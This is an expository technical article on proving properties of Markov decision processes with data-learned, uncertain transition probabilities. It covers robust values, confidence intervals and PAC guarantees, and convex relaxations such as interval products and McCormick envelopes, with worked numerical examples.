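# Convex over-approximation for verifying learned models with uncertain parameters

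## What is verified when a learned model's parameters are uncertain

Convex over-approximation is a method for proving properties of probabilistic models whose parameters lie within known ranges. It is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that systems meet stated requirements. For a probabilistic system, the requirement is usually a numerical bound, such as a collision probability below one in a thousand or an expected completion time under an hour. The proof needs a model, but a model learned from data has only estimated probabilities. If a failure probability is estimated at 0.3 but is actually 0.36, a requirement that holds for the estimate can fail for the true value. Verification must therefore check whether the requirement holds for every value in the range. The set of possible models is often curved in a way that makes its worst member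 hard to find, so the method replaces it with a larger, simpler set.

Most of this work concerns Markov models. A Markov chain consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent also picks an action in each state, and the state and action together determine the distribution over next states. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Fixing a policy leaves no choices, so the MDP then behaves as a Markov chain.

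People mostly check two kinds of property, reachability and expected reward. Reachability is the probability of ever entering some set of states, such as those in which a machine has broken down. Expected reward is the average total of numbers attached to the transitions, which may stand for profit, fuel or time. This total can be infinite over an unlimited horizon, so many authors multiply a reward received t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. According to the introductory survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a standard construction reduces more elaborate requirements about the order of events to these two.

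### The robust value

The uncertainty set is the set of parameter values, or of probability distributions, the model may have. For a learned model, it typically comes from confidence intervals around observed frequencies. The set is harder to work with than the best estimate alone, but it matters because a policy that does well at the estimate may not do well at other probabilities close by. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy's value depends on the transition probabilities in a rather complicated way.

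The robust value is the best result an agent can guarantee against the worst model in the uncertainty set. Each policy has a minimum value over the models in the set, and the robust value is the highest of these minimums. The literature often describes this as a game between the agent, which picks a policy, and an opponent, usually called "nature", which picks the model.

An uncertainty set is rectangular if one can choose the worst case independently for each state and action. The robust value V then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

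V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, U(s, a) is the uncertainty set at state s under action a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For reachability, one drops the reward and the discount factor and sets V to 1 at the target states. The minimisation inside the brackets, called the inner problem, finds the worst distribution in the set for one state and action. A program solves the equation by starting with a rough guess at V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values until they converge. Each round requires solving one inner problem per state and action, so the computation is tractable only if the inner problem is tractable.

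When each next state has its own probability interval, the inner problem can be solved by hand. Suppose three next states have values 0, 0.5 and 1, and intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.6]. The lower bounds add up to 0.6, leaving 0.4 to assign. The procedure in Suilen and colleagues assigns as much as possible to the state with the lowest value, then continues in order of increasing value. The first state gets 0.3 more, reaching its upper bound, and the second gets the remaining 0.1. The worst distribution is therefore (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with an expected value of 0.45.

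The equation lets the worst distribution at a state change from one visit to the next, even though an unknown probability in a learned model has a single true value. For rectangular sets, the robust value is the same whether or not the distribution can change, a result that Suilen and colleagues credit to Garud Iyengar.

### Two components that may fail

The inner problem gets harder when several uncertain parts jointly determine the distribution over next states. For example, a machine might have two components that fail independently during one step, the first with probability p in [0.2, 0.6] and the second with probability q in [0.1, 0.3]. These ranges come from a small example in Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*. The property to verify might be that the probability of exactly one component failing is at most 0.6.

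That probability is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q − 2pq. Its maximum over the two ranges is 0.58, so the answer is yes. But the term pq makes the expression non-linear, and with a dozen components each probability would be a product of a dozen unknowns. One way to avoid this is to treat the probabilities of the step's four possible outcomes (both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, neither fails) as the unknowns. The probability of exactly one failure is the sum of two of these, so it is linear in the new unknowns.

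The difficulty is now in the set of allowed distributions rather than the formula. The four numbers must form a distribution that comes from some p and some q in the allowed ranges. These distributions make up the product set, which contains every joint distribution obtained by multiplying one distribution from each component's uncertainty set.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, or equivalently, if every weighted average of its members is also a member. The intervals for p and q are both convex, but their product set is not, because it has two members whose average lies outside it.

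| Outcome | p = 0.2, q = 0.1 | p = 0.6, q = 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Only the first fails | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Only the second fails | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Neither fails | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

In the averaged distribution, the first component fails with probability 0.40 and the second with probability 0.20. If the failures were independent, both components would fail with probability 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, but the probability in the table is 0.10. No choice of p and q produces this distribution, since the two failure probabilities already force p = 0.4 and q = 0.2. The average describes a different machine, in which a coin toss before each step decides whether both components are in good condition or both in bad, so their failures are correlated.

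This effect requires uncertainty in both components. If q is known to be 0.1, the average of the distributions at p = 0.2 and p = 0.6 is the distribution at p = 0.4, and the product set is a straight segment. More generally, requiring independence can make a set of distributions non-convex. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) credits Richard Jeffrey with the simplest case: the set of all distributions that make two given propositions irrelevant to each other, with no further condition, is non-convex.

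### Why a larger set is safe

The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all weighted averages of the set's members. A convex set with flat faces has corners, called vertices, and every other point in it is a weighted average of them. Minimising or maximising a linear function over such a set is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. At least one vertex is always optimal.

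Grand-Clément uses the fact that a linear quantity has the same optimum over a set as over its convex hull, because its value at an average of several members cannot exceed the largest of their values. In the table, exactly one component fails with probability 0.26 in the first column and 0.54 in the second. The averaged distribution gives 0.40, so including it leaves the worst case unchanged, even though independent components cannot have that distribution. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) gives the same reasoning for keeping sets of distributions convex while assuming independence.

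The exactness holds only for linear quantities, though. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) notes that a convex set can contain distributions with dependent variables even if the variables are independent at every extreme point. The hull would therefore give a wrong answer for how strongly the two failures can be correlated. In practice, the hull of a product set can also have far too many vertices to list.

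Verification therefore often uses a set larger than the hull. A relaxation, or over-approximation, is a larger, easier set that contains the true uncertainty set, and a spurious distribution is one in the relaxation but not in the true set. Suppose a relaxation for the two-component machine gives a maximum of 0.59 for the probability of exactly one failure. Every product distribution is in the relaxation, so none gives a probability above 0.59, and the requirement of at most 0.6 holds. For a reward, the worst case is a minimum, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher, so the computed value is a lower bound. Schnitzer and colleagues use this to obtain policies that do at least as well as their computed value under every distribution in the original set. A method is sound if its positive verdict holds for every model in the uncertainty set. A sound bound is conservative if it is worse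 than the true worst case, as 0.59 would be here.

If the relaxation gave 0.65 instead, we could not tell from that number alone whether the requirement holds. The 0.65 might come from a real product distribution, in which case the requirement fails, or from a spurious one. For this machine it would have to be spurious, but that is not true in general.

*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives an example of a requirement that is true but that a relaxed check fails to prove. The example combines two automata, which are MDPs that can run side by side and synchronise on shared events. One event is possible only after the second automaton moves to a particular state, and that automaton's uncertainty set caps the probability of the move at 0.9. The requirement is that the event has at least a 0.1 probability of never happening,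 and the true combination meets it. The interval relaxation bounds each joint probability separately, multiplying the automata's lower bounds to get a lower bound and their upper bounds to get an upper bound. This allows a joint distribution that gives probability 0.90 to one outcome with the second automaton in that state and 0.05 to another, for a total of 0.95, which exceeds the cap. The probability that the event never happens is then only 0.05, so the check fails because of a distribution that the two automata could not produce.

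### Products and repeated parameters

A model's worst case is hard to compute when uncertain quantities multiply one another, as p and q do above, or when a single parameter appears in several places.

In an example from Grand-Clément, a single parameter p, anywhere between 0 and 1, affects two states. In the first state, the agent's better action earns 1 − p on average, so the worst case is p = 1. In the second, the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble on an action that earns 2p − 1 on average, and the worst case for the gamble is p = 0. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state and gambles half the time in the second, its average earnings are ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1), which is 0.25 whatever p is. If p is allowed to differ between the two states, the worst case is p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second, and the agent can guarantee only 0. Letting p differ is also a relaxation,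 and it is sound, but here it loses the entire guarantee of 0.25.

Repeated steps also multiply a probability by itself. If a component fails with probability p at each step, it survives three steps with probability (1 − p)³, and a reward over many steps combines many such powers.

Computing the worst case can be NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is convex, if the set links the transition probabilities at different states. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves all large instances in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem: given n places and a list of one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every place exactly once? Each place becomes a state, and the uncertainty set contains every table of transition probabilities that uses only existing roads and in which every row and every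 column sums to 1. This set is convex, but the column condition links the states. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each visit to the starting place, counting the initial one. In the worst case, the system returns there as rarely as possible, and the lowest possible discounted reward equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the round trip exists. An algorithm that always computed the worst case quickly could therefore be used to solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly.

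The agent in that construction has no choices to make, so the hardness comes entirely from evaluating one fixed policy. Suilen and colleagues collect similar complexity results for discounted rewards. Evaluating a policy takes polynomial time if the uncertainty set is both convex and rectangular, but is NP-hard in general if the set lacks either property. The uncertainty sets of many learned models lack both.

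In an MDP, products arise when several components move at the same time, and a parameter recurs when one physical quantity influences many transitions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes a Mars rover whose chance of successful communication at every position depends on the reliabilities of the same two satellite channels. The paper represents the rover with a parametric model, whose probabilities are expressions in a few shared parameters. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables, each with a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. A joint probability is the product of one entry from each table, and the same entry appears in many of the products that a query sums. In a neural network, an uncertain weight multiplies a signal that depends on the uncertain weights of earlier layers, and a single weight near the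 input can affect the output along many paths.

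## Building uncertainty sets from data

Learning an uncertainty set starts with running the system, or a simulator of it, and recording the state, action and next state at every step. These records give the number of times each action was tried in each state and the number of times each next state followed.

To turn the counts into a set, one first chooses β, the acceptable probability that the set excludes the true model. Schnitzer and colleagues use 0.0001 in their experiments on factored MDPs, whose states consist of several components. One then divides β among all the quantities to estimate, and each quantity gets a range that excludes its true value with probability at most its share. Together, the ranges define the uncertain model, which contains the true model with confidence 1 − β. An action never tried in a state gets the range [0, 1] for every outcome.

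### Intervals and balls

Suppose an outcome followed in x = 200 of n = 1,000 trials, and its share of the error probability is δ = 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, contains the values of the unknown probability p that are reasonably compatible with this count. At its lower end, 200 or more successes would have probability δ/2. At its upper end, 200 or fewer would have probability δ/2. The formulas are:

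lower end = B(δ/2; x, n − x + 1)

upper end = B(1 − δ/2; x + 1, n − x)

Here B(α; u, v) is the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters u and v, which standard statistical software computes. The lower end is 0 if x = 0, and the upper end is 1 if x = n. For 200 successes in 1,000 trials, the interval is about [0.160, 0.244].

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares this interval with alternatives. Several popular ones, such as the Wald interval and the uncorrected Wilson interval, are unsuitable for verification because for some values of p they contain the true value less often than the confidence level requires. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but wider interval, x/n ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which here is about [0.138, 0.262].

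The other common construction covers a whole distribution at once. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The Weissman L1 ball contains every distribution within distance ε of the observed frequencies, where

ε = √( 2 [ln(2^a − 2) − ln δ] / n )

and a is the number of possible outcomes. With two outcomes and the same data, ε = √(2 × (0.693 + 6.908) / 1,000), or about 0.123. Whatever one probability gains the other loses, and both changes count towards the distance, so each probability can move by at most half of ε, about 0.062. That is exactly Hoeffding's interval, and almost half as wide again as Clopper–Pearson.

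With more outcomes, neither set necessarily contains the other. Take four outcomes that each occurred 250 times in 1,000 trials, with a total error probability of 0.001. Each probability can move by about 0.05 within the Clopper–Pearson intervals and by 0.069 within the L1 ball. But the intervals also allow two probabilities to rise together while the other two fall, shifting almost 0.1 of probability in total, whereas the ball limits the total shift to 0.069. Some relaxations need separate bounds on each probability, and Schnitzer and colleagues show that computing Clopper–Pearson intervals directly gives tighter bounds than deriving them from an L1 ball.

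### Dividing the error budget

The usual way to divide β among k quantities is to let each range fail with probability at most β/k. By the union bound, the probability that at least one range fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most β. This holds even if the failures are not independent. For intervals, k is the number of unknown probabilities, and for L1 balls, it is the number of unknown distributions.

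The range widens slowly as the share δ shrinks. The width of Hoeffding's interval is proportional to the square root of ln(2/δ), so cutting δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 makes it only 38% wider.

Meggendorfer and colleagues describe two ways to use less of the budget. A distribution with two outcomes needs only one interval, since the second probability is 1 minus the first. And because samples from different distributions are independent, multiplying the probabilities of success instead of adding the probabilities of failure gives each of m distributions a share of 1 − (1 − β)^(1/m). For β = 0.1 and ten distributions, this raises the share only from 0.01 to about 0.0105.

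### Learning components separately

Three independent components with four outcomes each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint outcomes. Flat counting treats the system as a single unit and must estimate 64 joint probabilities for each state and action. Factored counting treats each component separately and estimates 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 marginal probabilities. Dividing β = 0.001 by 64 instead of 12 makes Hoeffding's intervals about 8% wider.

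The larger benefit is that each quantity gets more data. Suppose each of the three components has four states and its next state depends only on its current one. Under flat counting, a trial adds data only for the joint state in which it began, which is one of 64. Under factored counting, the same trial adds to the counts of all three components, and each state of a component occurs in 16 of the joint states. If the trials are spread evenly, each component's distribution has 16 times as much data as each joint distribution, which makes Hoeffding's intervals four times narrower. Multiplying the components back together combines their errors and reduces this gain, but Schnitzer and colleagues still needed less than a tenth as many samples on an aircraft benchmark.

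Parameter tying pools counts in a similar way. In a parametric model, two transitions from different states may have the same probability expression, for example because both require the same radio link to work. Their trials then repeat one experiment, so one can add up the trials and successes and use the resulting interval for both transitions. If ten such transitions each had 200 successes in 1,000 trials, pooling would give 2,000 successes in 10,000 trials, and the Clopper–Pearson interval at δ = 0.001 would shrink from [0.160, 0.244] to about [0.187, 0.213].

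Tying also splits the budget into fewer shares, because it is now divided only among the distinct expressions that contain a parameter. One benchmark in Schnitzer and colleagues' work on shared parameters has 59,962 transitions but only 61 distinct expressions. Tying does not help with expressions that are related but not identical, such as 0.5θ and 0.6θ. Using that relationship requires projecting the intervals into the space of parameter values.

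### The guarantee for the true model

The procedure gives a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, a bound that holds with a stated probability over the data. Let M be the true model, and let U be a set of models built from the data so that it contains M with probability at least 1 − β. Let π be the policy computed from U, and let v be its computed robust value. Schnitzer and colleagues state the theorem for factored MDPs, which is that the value of π in M is at least v with probability at least 1 − β.

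Suppose M is in U. The worst value of π over U is a minimum over a set of models that includes M, so it cannot exceed the value of π in M. A sound method computes v no greater than that worst value, so v is also at most the value of π in M. Since M is in U with probability at least 1 − β, this bound holds with at least that probability.

A relaxation of U contains M whenever U does, so the guarantee holds with the same confidence and v only becomes more conservative. The guarantee also holds even though π depends on the data, because a set that contains M gives a valid bound for every policy at once.

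However, the sample size must be fixed in advance. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that collecting more data whenever the bound is too loose invalidates the guarantee if each round is allowed the full error probability. They find this mistake in the correctness proofs of six earlier methods. If an interval has a 0.001 probability of being wrong at 100 samples and again at 200, the probability that it is wrong at least once can exceed 0.001. With unlimited rounds, some interval eventually excludes the true value, because the width of a standard interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n while the random error of the observed frequency shrinks slightly more slowly.

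One remedy is to divide the budget over the rounds as well, for example by giving round i a fraction 6/(π²i²) of it (here π is the number 3.14…). The first round gets 61%, the second 15%, and the fractions of all rounds add up to 1. Another remedy is to use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, however long the series runs. Kueffner and colleagues found that the best confidence sequences were nearly as precise as an interval computed only once.

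### Sampling whole settings

The PAC guarantee assumes a single true model. But a delivery drone flies in different winds each day, and each day's winds give a different MDP. A worst-case bound over all possible weather may be too pessimistic to use. The scenario approach instead treats the parameters as random draws from an unknown distribution. It samples parameter settings, checks the property in each, and bounds the probability that a new setting violates the property.

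Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, give a formula for the case in which the property holds in all K sampled settings. The probability of a violation in a fresh setting is then at most ν, with confidence 1 − α, where

α = (1 − ν)^K + Kν(1 − ν)^(K−1)

For K = 1,000 and ν = 0.01, α is about 0.0005, so after 1,000 successes one can be 99.95% confident that a fresh setting satisfies the property with probability at least 99%. The formula does not depend on the number of states or parameters, so a drone model with 266,880 states and 2,500 parameters needs no more samples than a tiny model. In this version, the property holds in a setting if some policy achieves the goal there, and that policy may differ between settings.

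The formula also applies only if each sampled setting can be analysed exactly. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, remove this requirement when evaluating a fixed policy. For each sampled environment, they learn intervals from trajectories, as above, and compute a lower bound on the policy's performance that is valid with probability 1 − γ. Their experiments used γ = 0.0001 and, for most benchmarks, 300 verification environments. The chance that all 300 bounds are valid is then only about 97%, below the 99% overall confidence they wanted. Their theorem therefore allows a few of the bounds to be invalid and counts those environments as violations.

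For the drone, the policy had a guaranteed success probability of 0.71, with at most a 2.7% risk that its success probability would be lower in a new environment. The user can also discard the worst environments in the sample, which may raise the guaranteed performance but raises the risk. Discarding five of the 300 environments increased the risk bound to 5.2%.

A PAC guarantee for one learned model bounds how badly a policy can perform in the system that produced the data, whereas a scenario guarantee bounds how often a policy will fall short across systems or days like those in the sample. The scenario guarantee does not limit how badly the policy performs when it does fall short, and it no longer holds if conditions in use follow a different distribution from the sample.

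### Assumptions behind the set

Factored counting assumes that the components are independent given the current state and action. In the aircraft benchmark of Schnitzer and colleagues, two aircraft move independently until they collide. A gust that pushed both off course at once would break the assumption, and more data on each aircraft separately would not reveal the dependence.

The coin-toss machine from the earlier table shows how to detect the problem. Its two components fail with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and they fail together with probability 0.10. Suppose the observed frequencies over 10,000 steps match these numbers exactly. With δ = 0.001 for each interval, the components' failure probabilities are at most 0.416 and 0.213, so if they were independent, both would fail with probability at most 0.089. But the interval for joint failures, computed from their own count, starts at 0.090,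 so the components are almost certainly not independent. With much less data, the intervals would overlap and the dependence would go unnoticed. Counting each component's failures separately would not reveal it with any amount of data.

Parameter tying relies on known structure, and if that structure is wrong, it can produce a narrow interval that excludes the true values. Suppose two transitions are assumed to share a probability, but one succeeds in 50 of 500 trials and the other in 150 of 500. Pooling gives 200 successes in 1,000 trials and the interval [0.160, 0.244]. If the true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, the interval contains neither. Computing separate intervals before pooling exposes the error, since the first ends at about 0.15 and the second begins at about 0.24. For parameters that appear in several expressions, Schnitzer and colleagues get a similar warning when no parameter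 value satisfies all the intervals.

Most methods also assume known support, meaning a correct list of the outcomes that can follow each action. If a listed outcome never occurs in 1,000 trials, its Clopper–Pearson interval at δ = 0.001 is about [0, 0.0076]. Because this interval includes zero, the worst case may remove the transition and make some states unreachable. Kueffner and colleagues illustrate the effect with a coin tossed until it lands heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any positive probability, and 0 otherwise. An interval that includes zero therefore gives a robust value of 0, no matter how short it is. If we know that heads is possible, we can replace the lower bound with a tiny positive number, and the robust value becomes 1.

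An outcome missing from the list is more dangerous, because the set then assigns it probability zero and excludes the true model. If the list is unknown, a known minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities can replace it. Meggendorfer and colleagues keep sampling until the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes sum to more than one minus this minimum, which leaves too little probability for another outcome. Without either the list or a minimum, no finite amount of data can rule out a rare unseen transition, and Kueffner and colleagues point out that PAC guarantees for reachability over an unlimited horizon are then impossible in general.

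## Relaxing the product of independent components

When several independent components change in the same step, the inner problem is to find the worst distribution in their product set. With either intervals or L1 balls, each component's uncertainty set is a polytope, a convex set with flat faces and finitely many vertices. The product set of two polytopes is generally curved and non-convex, but its exact worst case is sometimes easy to find.

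### Checking the vertices

Schnitzer and colleagues prove that a linear function over a product of polytopes reaches its minimum and maximum at products of the polytopes' vertices. Write P ⊗ Q for the joint distribution of two independent components with distributions P and Q, and take any P and Q from the two uncertainty sets. P is a weighted average of the vertices P₁, …, Pₘ of its set, with weights λ₁, …, λₘ. Likewise, Q is a weighted average of vertices Q₁, …, Qₖ with weights θ₁, …, θₖ. Multiplying out gives:

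P ⊗ Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢθⱼ (Pᵢ ⊗ Qⱼ)

The weights λᵢθⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, so P ⊗ Q is a weighted average of vertex products. A linear function's value at P ⊗ Q therefore lies between its lowest and highest values at the vertex products. The vertex products belong to the product set, so the function reaches both of these values on the set. The argument extends to more components by adding them one at a time.

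For the two-component machine, with p in [0.2, 0.6] and q in [0.1, 0.3], the vertices are the ends of the ranges. The probability that exactly one component fails, p + q − 2pq, takes these values:

| p | q | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 |

The exact range is therefore [0.26, 0.58], which proves the requirement of at most 0.6.

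It is enough to list the vertices of all components but one. When those components are fixed at vertices, the problem is linear in the remaining component's distribution. If that component has interval bounds on its probabilities, the sorting procedure for interval models solves the problem directly.

### Why listing vertices can fail

A component can have very many vertices. Suppose it has k outcomes, with k even, each with the interval [0, 2/k]. Every distribution that gives 2/k to half of the outcomes and 0 to the others is a vertex, so the number of vertices is the binomial coefficient "k choose k/2", which is 6 for four outcomes, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty. It grows roughly as 2^k/√k. Two such components with ten outcomes each have 63,504 vertex products, and three have 16 million. Value iteration would have to consider them for every state and action in every round.

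An L1 ball can have even more vertices. Schnitzer and colleagues give the same lower bound for the ball of radius 1 around the uniform distribution. The bound is correct, but the half-and-half distributions they again base it on are not vertices of this ball. With four outcomes, (½, ½, 0, 0) is the average of (¾, ¼, 0, 0) and (¼, ¾, 0, 0), which are also in the ball. The bound holds because the ball has more vertices than there are half-and-half distributions. Each vertex is obtained from the uniform distribution by moving all the probability of half the outcomes to a single other outcome, which gives 12 vertices for four outcomes and 1,260 for ten.

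These are extreme cases, and a set whose centre gives one outcome a probability close to 1 can have far fewer vertices. But the growth causes problems in practice, as when Hashemi, Hermanns and Turrini (2016), in *Compositional Reasoning for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, converted interval models into ordinary probabilistic automata with one transition per vertex, which can make the model exponentially larger.

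### Earlier solvers and their guarantees

Some earlier work gave the non-linear problem to a general-purpose solver. In *Using mathematical programming to solve Factored Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Probabilities*, Delgado, de Barros and colleagues (2011) approximate the value function by a weighted sum of simple basis functions. In a computer network, for example, one basis function might be 1 when a particular machine is running and 0 otherwise. They optimise the weights and the uncertain probabilities together. They prove that the optimum is exact if the basis functions can represent the true value function, but one rarely knows in advance whether they can.

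The result also requires the solver to find the global optimum, but many non-linear solvers search locally. Suppose the machine's ranges were [0.2, 0.9] for p and [0.1, 0.7] for q. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.7, the probability that exactly one component fails is 0.62, and every small permitted change lowers it. A local search that starts nearby would stop there and report 0.62, although the probability is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and q = 0.1. This error is dangerous for verification because it understates the worst case, whereas a relaxation can only overstate it.

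Liu, Wiesemann and Yue (2024), in *An MILP-Based Solution Scheme for Factored and Robust Factored Markov Decision Processes*, also use basis functions, but with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. In each round, the algorithm solves a mixed-integer program to find the constraint, across all states and actions, that the current value function violates most, then adds it. The algorithm always terminates. Under an additional condition on the model, its output is close to a stationary point, which no small change improves to first order but which need not be a global optimum. Liu and colleagues note that the result overestimates the reward that the best policy can guarantee, so it cannot serve as a proven lower bound.

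They also show that finding the worst distribution in a product set is PPAD-hard, even with two components. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria in games, and most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves all of them. The hardness result is consistent with the vertex theorem because a polytope defined by few inequalities can have an enormous number of vertices.

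One way to get a linear program is to drop independence. Liu and colleagues study the set of all joint distributions whose marginals (the distributions of the individual components) lie in the components' uncertainty sets. For the two-component machine, this relaxation allows the failures to exclude each other or coincide as far as possible, so the probability of exactly one failure can be anywhere in [0, 0.90].

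More data would not remove this conservativeness. Even if we knew p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the relaxation would give [0.20, 0.60], while independence gives exactly 0.44. Liu and colleagues also propose a tighter relaxation that updates the components one after another.

### Multiplying the intervals

The interval relaxation multiplies the components' lower bounds together and their upper bounds together, which keeps some information about independence. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, multiply the components' inequalities together to prove that the relaxation contains the product set for any number of components. PRISM, a widely used program for verifying probabilistic models, uses this relaxation to combine interval models.

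The two-component machine has the following intervals. The last column is a distribution that satisfies them all.

| Outcome | Interval | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | [0.02, 0.18] | 0.02 |
| Only the first fails | [0.14, 0.54] | 0.54 |
| Only the second fails | [0.04, 0.24] | 0.16 |
| Neither fails | [0.28, 0.72] | 0.28 |

The probability that both components fail or neither does is at least 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.30, so the probability that exactly one fails is at most 0.70. The distribution in the table reaches this maximum. The minimum is 0.18, because the lower bounds for the two outcomes with exactly one failure add up to 0.18 and the intervals for the other two outcomes leave room for the remaining 0.82. The range [0.18, 0.70] does not settle whether the probability is at most 0.6.

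The distribution in the table is spurious. The probability that both components fail is 0.02 only if p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, but the probability that neither fails is 0.28 only if p = 0.6 and q = 0.3. The relaxation bounds each product separately, so it can use low failure probabilities for one outcome and high ones for another. Checking the marginals would not reveal this, because the components' failure probabilities, 0.56 and 0.18, are both within range.

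Other spurious distributions imply component probabilities outside their allowed ranges. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example (0.18, 0.14, 0.24, 0.44), with the outcomes in the same order as in the table. It satisfies all four intervals, but the second component fails with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, above its limit of 0.3. Hashemi and colleagues report that an earlier method for combining interval models did not handle spurious distributions correctly, which left a gap in its proof that equivalent components are interchangeable.

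### McCormick envelopes

The interval relaxation is loose because it discards p and q after computing the bounds. Garth McCormick's 1976 method keeps them as variables and introduces another variable, h, to stand for their product. If p is in [a, b] and q is in [c, d], the differences p − a, b − p, q − c and d − q are all non-negative, and so are their products. Multiplying out four of these products and replacing pq by h gives four linear inequalities:

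| Non-negative product | Inequality |
|---|---|
| (p − a)(q − c) ≥ 0 | h ≥ cp + aq − ac |
| (b − p)(d − q) ≥ 0 | h ≥ dp + bq − bd |
| (b − p)(q − c) ≥ 0 | h ≤ cp + bq − bc |
| (p − a)(d − q) ≥ 0 | h ≤ dp + aq − ad |

For the machine, h is the probability that both components fail, and exactly one fails with probability p + q − 2h. The second inequality is h ≥ 0.3p + 0.6q − 0.18. Substituting it gives

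p + q − 2h ≤ 0.36 + 0.4p − 0.2q

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, where it equals 0.58. The fourth inequality, h ≤ 0.3p + 0.2q − 0.06, gives a lower bound of 0.12 + 0.4p + 0.6q, which is at least 0.26. The McCormick range is therefore [0.26, 0.58], which matches the exact range and is enough to prove the requirement.

When two components have two outcomes each, the two ranges agree for every linear function of the joint distribution. The four inequalities describe a tetrahedron in the space of p, q and h. At each corner, p and q are both at an end of their range and h equals pq. The other three joint probabilities, p − h, q − h and 1 − p − q + h, are linear in p, q and h. Any linear function of the joint distribution therefore reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the tetrahedron, which are all true products.

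The spurious distribution from the interval relaxation lies outside the tetrahedron. With p = 0.56 and q = 0.18, the second inequality requires a joint failure probability of at least 0.096, but this distribution has a joint failure probability of 0.02.

### The linear program for two components

Now suppose that the components have N and M outcomes. Let pᵢ in [aᵢ, bᵢ] and qⱼ in [cⱼ, dⱼ] be their probabilities, let hᵢⱼ stand for pᵢqⱼ, and let Vᵢⱼ be the value of the next state for that pair of outcomes. The program minimises Σ Vᵢⱼhᵢⱼ under these constraints:

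| Constraint | Number |
|---|---|
| aᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ bᵢ | 2N |
| cⱼ ≤ qⱼ ≤ dⱼ | 2M |
| hᵢⱼ ≥ cⱼpᵢ + aᵢqⱼ − aᵢcⱼ | NM |
| hᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼpᵢ + bᵢqⱼ − bᵢdⱼ | NM |
| hᵢⱼ ≤ cⱼpᵢ + bᵢqⱼ − bᵢcⱼ | NM |
| hᵢⱼ ≤ dⱼpᵢ + aᵢqⱼ − aᵢdⱼ | NM |
| Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ qⱼ = 1 | 2 |
| Σ hᵢⱼ = 1 | 1 |

The total is 4NM + 2N + 2M + 3 constraints, or 443 for two components with ten outcomes each. The program in the appendix of Schnitzer and colleagues' paper has two fewer, because it requires the joint probabilities hᵢⱼ to sum to 1 but not the probabilities of each component. It is still sound, since removing constraints cannot shrink the relaxation. It is also still exact when each component has two outcomes, provided that subtracting the endpoints of one outcome's interval from 1 gives the other's, as with [0.2, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.8].

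With three outcomes, omitting the equations can loosen the bound. Suppose the first component's outcomes have the intervals [0.2, 0.4], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.5], and the second component's have [0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 0.9]. The first component's first outcome has probability at most 0.4. But the shorter program can set the second component's probabilities to 0.3 and 0.9, which add up to 1.2. The joint probabilities that involve the first outcome can then total 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, and the others can be small enough that all the joint probabilities sum to 1. Requiring each component's probabilities to sum to 1 restores the maximum of 0.4.

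Adding N + M marginal equations tightens the program further. Independence implies that the sum of hᵢⱼ over j equals pᵢ and the sum over i equals qⱼ, but these equations do not follow from the constraints in the table. Suppose both components have three outcomes, each with probability at most 0.5. The probability that exactly one component produces its first outcome is then at most 0.5. The program in the table allows a probability of 0.625 for this event, and adding the marginal equations lowers the maximum to 0.5.

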